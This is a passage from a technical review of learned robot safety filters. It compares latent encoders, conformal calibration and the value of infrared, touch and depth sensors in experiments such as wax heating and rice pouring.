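- The safety latent comes from a separate encoder trained only on the labels, while the planner keeps using the original world model.

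They trained a classifier on each latent and calibrated it with the conformal rule to miss at most 2% of hazards.

| Measure | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards caused by the block that the filter accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
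| Episodes ending in a wall contact | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending in a block contact | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The first three rows use recorded random actions, and the others use the planner. With the planner, the filter on the safety latent used a different classifier, one that rejected 19% of safe actions in the recorded data. The goal figures cover the 109 of 150 episodes in which the block didn't cut off the goal.

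With the filter on the safety latent, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, while wall contacts fell from 37% to 6% and block contacts from 11% to 1%. There were fewer wall contacts with the other two filters, perhaps partly because they often stopped the ball permanently. With those filters, more than 60% of episodes ended with neither a goal nor a contact, compared with 22% with the filter on the safety latent.

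To test whether each latent kept information about the block, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the safety latent was correct on both scenes in 86% of pairs, compared with 10% for the jointly trained latent and 0% for the planner latent. The planner's encoder had discarded information about the block that was present in the images.

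All three filters missed about 2% of hazards overall, but the filter on the planner latent missed 15% of the hazards caused by the block. The conformal guarantee covers only the average miss rate, and most hazards involved walls, so a filter can meet the guarantee while missing many hazards of a less common kind.

The results favour a separate safety encoder, but they come from one environment and one world model. Mootz and colleagues also trained the joint version only once, and it might work better if the labels had more weight in the loss.

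### Does adding a camera make the filter less cautious?

Mootz and colleagues also trained a classifier on the ball's position and velocity alone. At the same 2% miss rate, it rejected 56% of safe actions, compared with 30% for the planner latent and 16% for the safety latent, both of which also use images.

The planner latent doesn't contain the block, so seeing the block can't explain the difference between 56% and 30%. The walls never move, so position and velocity already determine which actions hit a wall. The planner latent may make this relation easier for the classifier to learn. A classifier given the exact full state, including the block's position, refused 26% of safe actions, more than the classifier given the safety latent, even though an image can't add any information to the full state. These figures therefore compare trained classifiers and don't measure how much information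 each sensor provides.

The scene pairs are better evidence that the camera helps. A filter without images would have to produce the same output for both scenes in each pair, while the filter that used the safety latent usually distinguished them.

### Constraints that a camera cannot show

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, study dangers that an ordinary colour camera shows poorly or too late. In one experiment, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must keep the wax below 72°C. In another, it tilts an opaque bottle that may or may not contain rice, and must not spill any.

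Temperature is hard to read from a colour image. A colour image removes an estimated 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, while an infrared image removes 80%. These estimates come from a simple classifier run on the encoded images. Its 87% accuracy on colour images mostly reflects how rarely the wax was too hot.

One of the three filters trained for the wax used infrared images only during training. Its world model received colour images but had to predict both colour and infrared images. The task policy always left the pan on the hotplate, so a good filter had to lift it in time.

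| Task | Sensors in training | Sensors in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax | Colour camera | Colour camera | Lifted the pan in 3 of 20 runs |
| Wax | Colour and infrared cameras | Both | Lifted the pan in 20 of 20 runs |
| Wax | Colour camera, with infrared images to predict | Colour camera | Lifted the pan in 20 of 20 runs |
| Rice | Colour camera | Colour camera | Poured from an empty bottle in 18% of runs |
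| Rice | Colour camera and touch sensor | Both | Poured from an empty bottle in 60% of runs |

The robot learned from infrared images in training that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it didn't learn to read the temperature from colour images. When the filter ran without infrared, it therefore intervened earlier on average, and at much more variable temperatures, than the filter with infrared, which intervened close to the limit.

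A filter can even learn actions that keep a failure from showing in its images. In a related simulation, a vehicle overheats on a hot surface, but colour images show the damage only after the vehicle leaves. The filter trained on colour images kept the vehicle on the surface, where the damage stayed invisible. With infrared images, the filter drove the vehicle off in time.

In the rice task, colour images show a spill clearly once it has happened but don't show whether the bottle is full. In over half of the 50 cases in which the next actions caused a spill, the world model with only a camera predicted a spill probability below 20%. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, it did so in only one case.

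Kim and colleagues then used conformal calibration to limit missed spills to 12%. To meet that limit, the camera-only filter had to refuse any action with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could use a threshold of 24%. Calibration made the two filters equally safe, and both let the robot spill in 14% of runs when the bottle was full. The filter with touch was less conservative and let the robot pour more than three times as often when the bottle was empty.

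### Depth, touch and missing sensors

*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) also uses more information in training than in use. It uses a barrier function with privileged information to train a filter that receives only onboard observations, including colour images. The filters it is compared with receive the exact position of a nearby person even during the test.

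Depth sensors measure the distances that a colour image lacks, but their errors can make a robot treat its own body as an obstacle. *VLPSA* (2026) uses depth cameras and laser scanners in a filter that protects a whole robot arm. A depth camera measures a point's direction more accurately than its distance, so the method ignores readings inside an ellipse that surrounds each point of the arm and is stretched along the camera's line of sight. Without this step, the arm might try to avoid itself, or the filter might find no permitted action.

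Touch sensing is common in recent robot controllers but seems rare in safety filters. *TACTIC* (2026) predicts contact forces from touch and vision and adds a penalty to the planning objective when a force exceeds a limit, so the planner may accept some excess force if the task benefits enough. *TacForeSight* (2026) predicts future touch signals to improve control but has no safety filter. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, mentions a filter for robots that dress people, based on a learned model of force feedback. The survey describes latent safety filters and similar methods as useful in practice but without strict guarantees.

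There also seems to be little work on filters that lose a sensor during operation. Research on missing sensors mostly concerns task policies, and even there, *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) notes that few tests use real robots whose vision fails during a task. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) says that sensor loss is largely unaddressed in imitation learning, where robots learn from demonstrations.

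A filter's calibration also holds only for the sensors it was calibrated with. Suppose the touch sensor in the rice task fails, and the robot switches to the world model that needs only a camera but keeps the 24% threshold. The filter would then accept more than half of the actions that caused the recorded spills. It would have to switch to the 2% threshold too, which requires the software to detect that the sensor has failed. According to *RAPID* (2026), robot software often cannot do this reliably. The RAPID system updates a list of available sensors whenever someone connects or disconnects a USB device, but a sensor that stays connected and sends wrong readings would still appear on the list.
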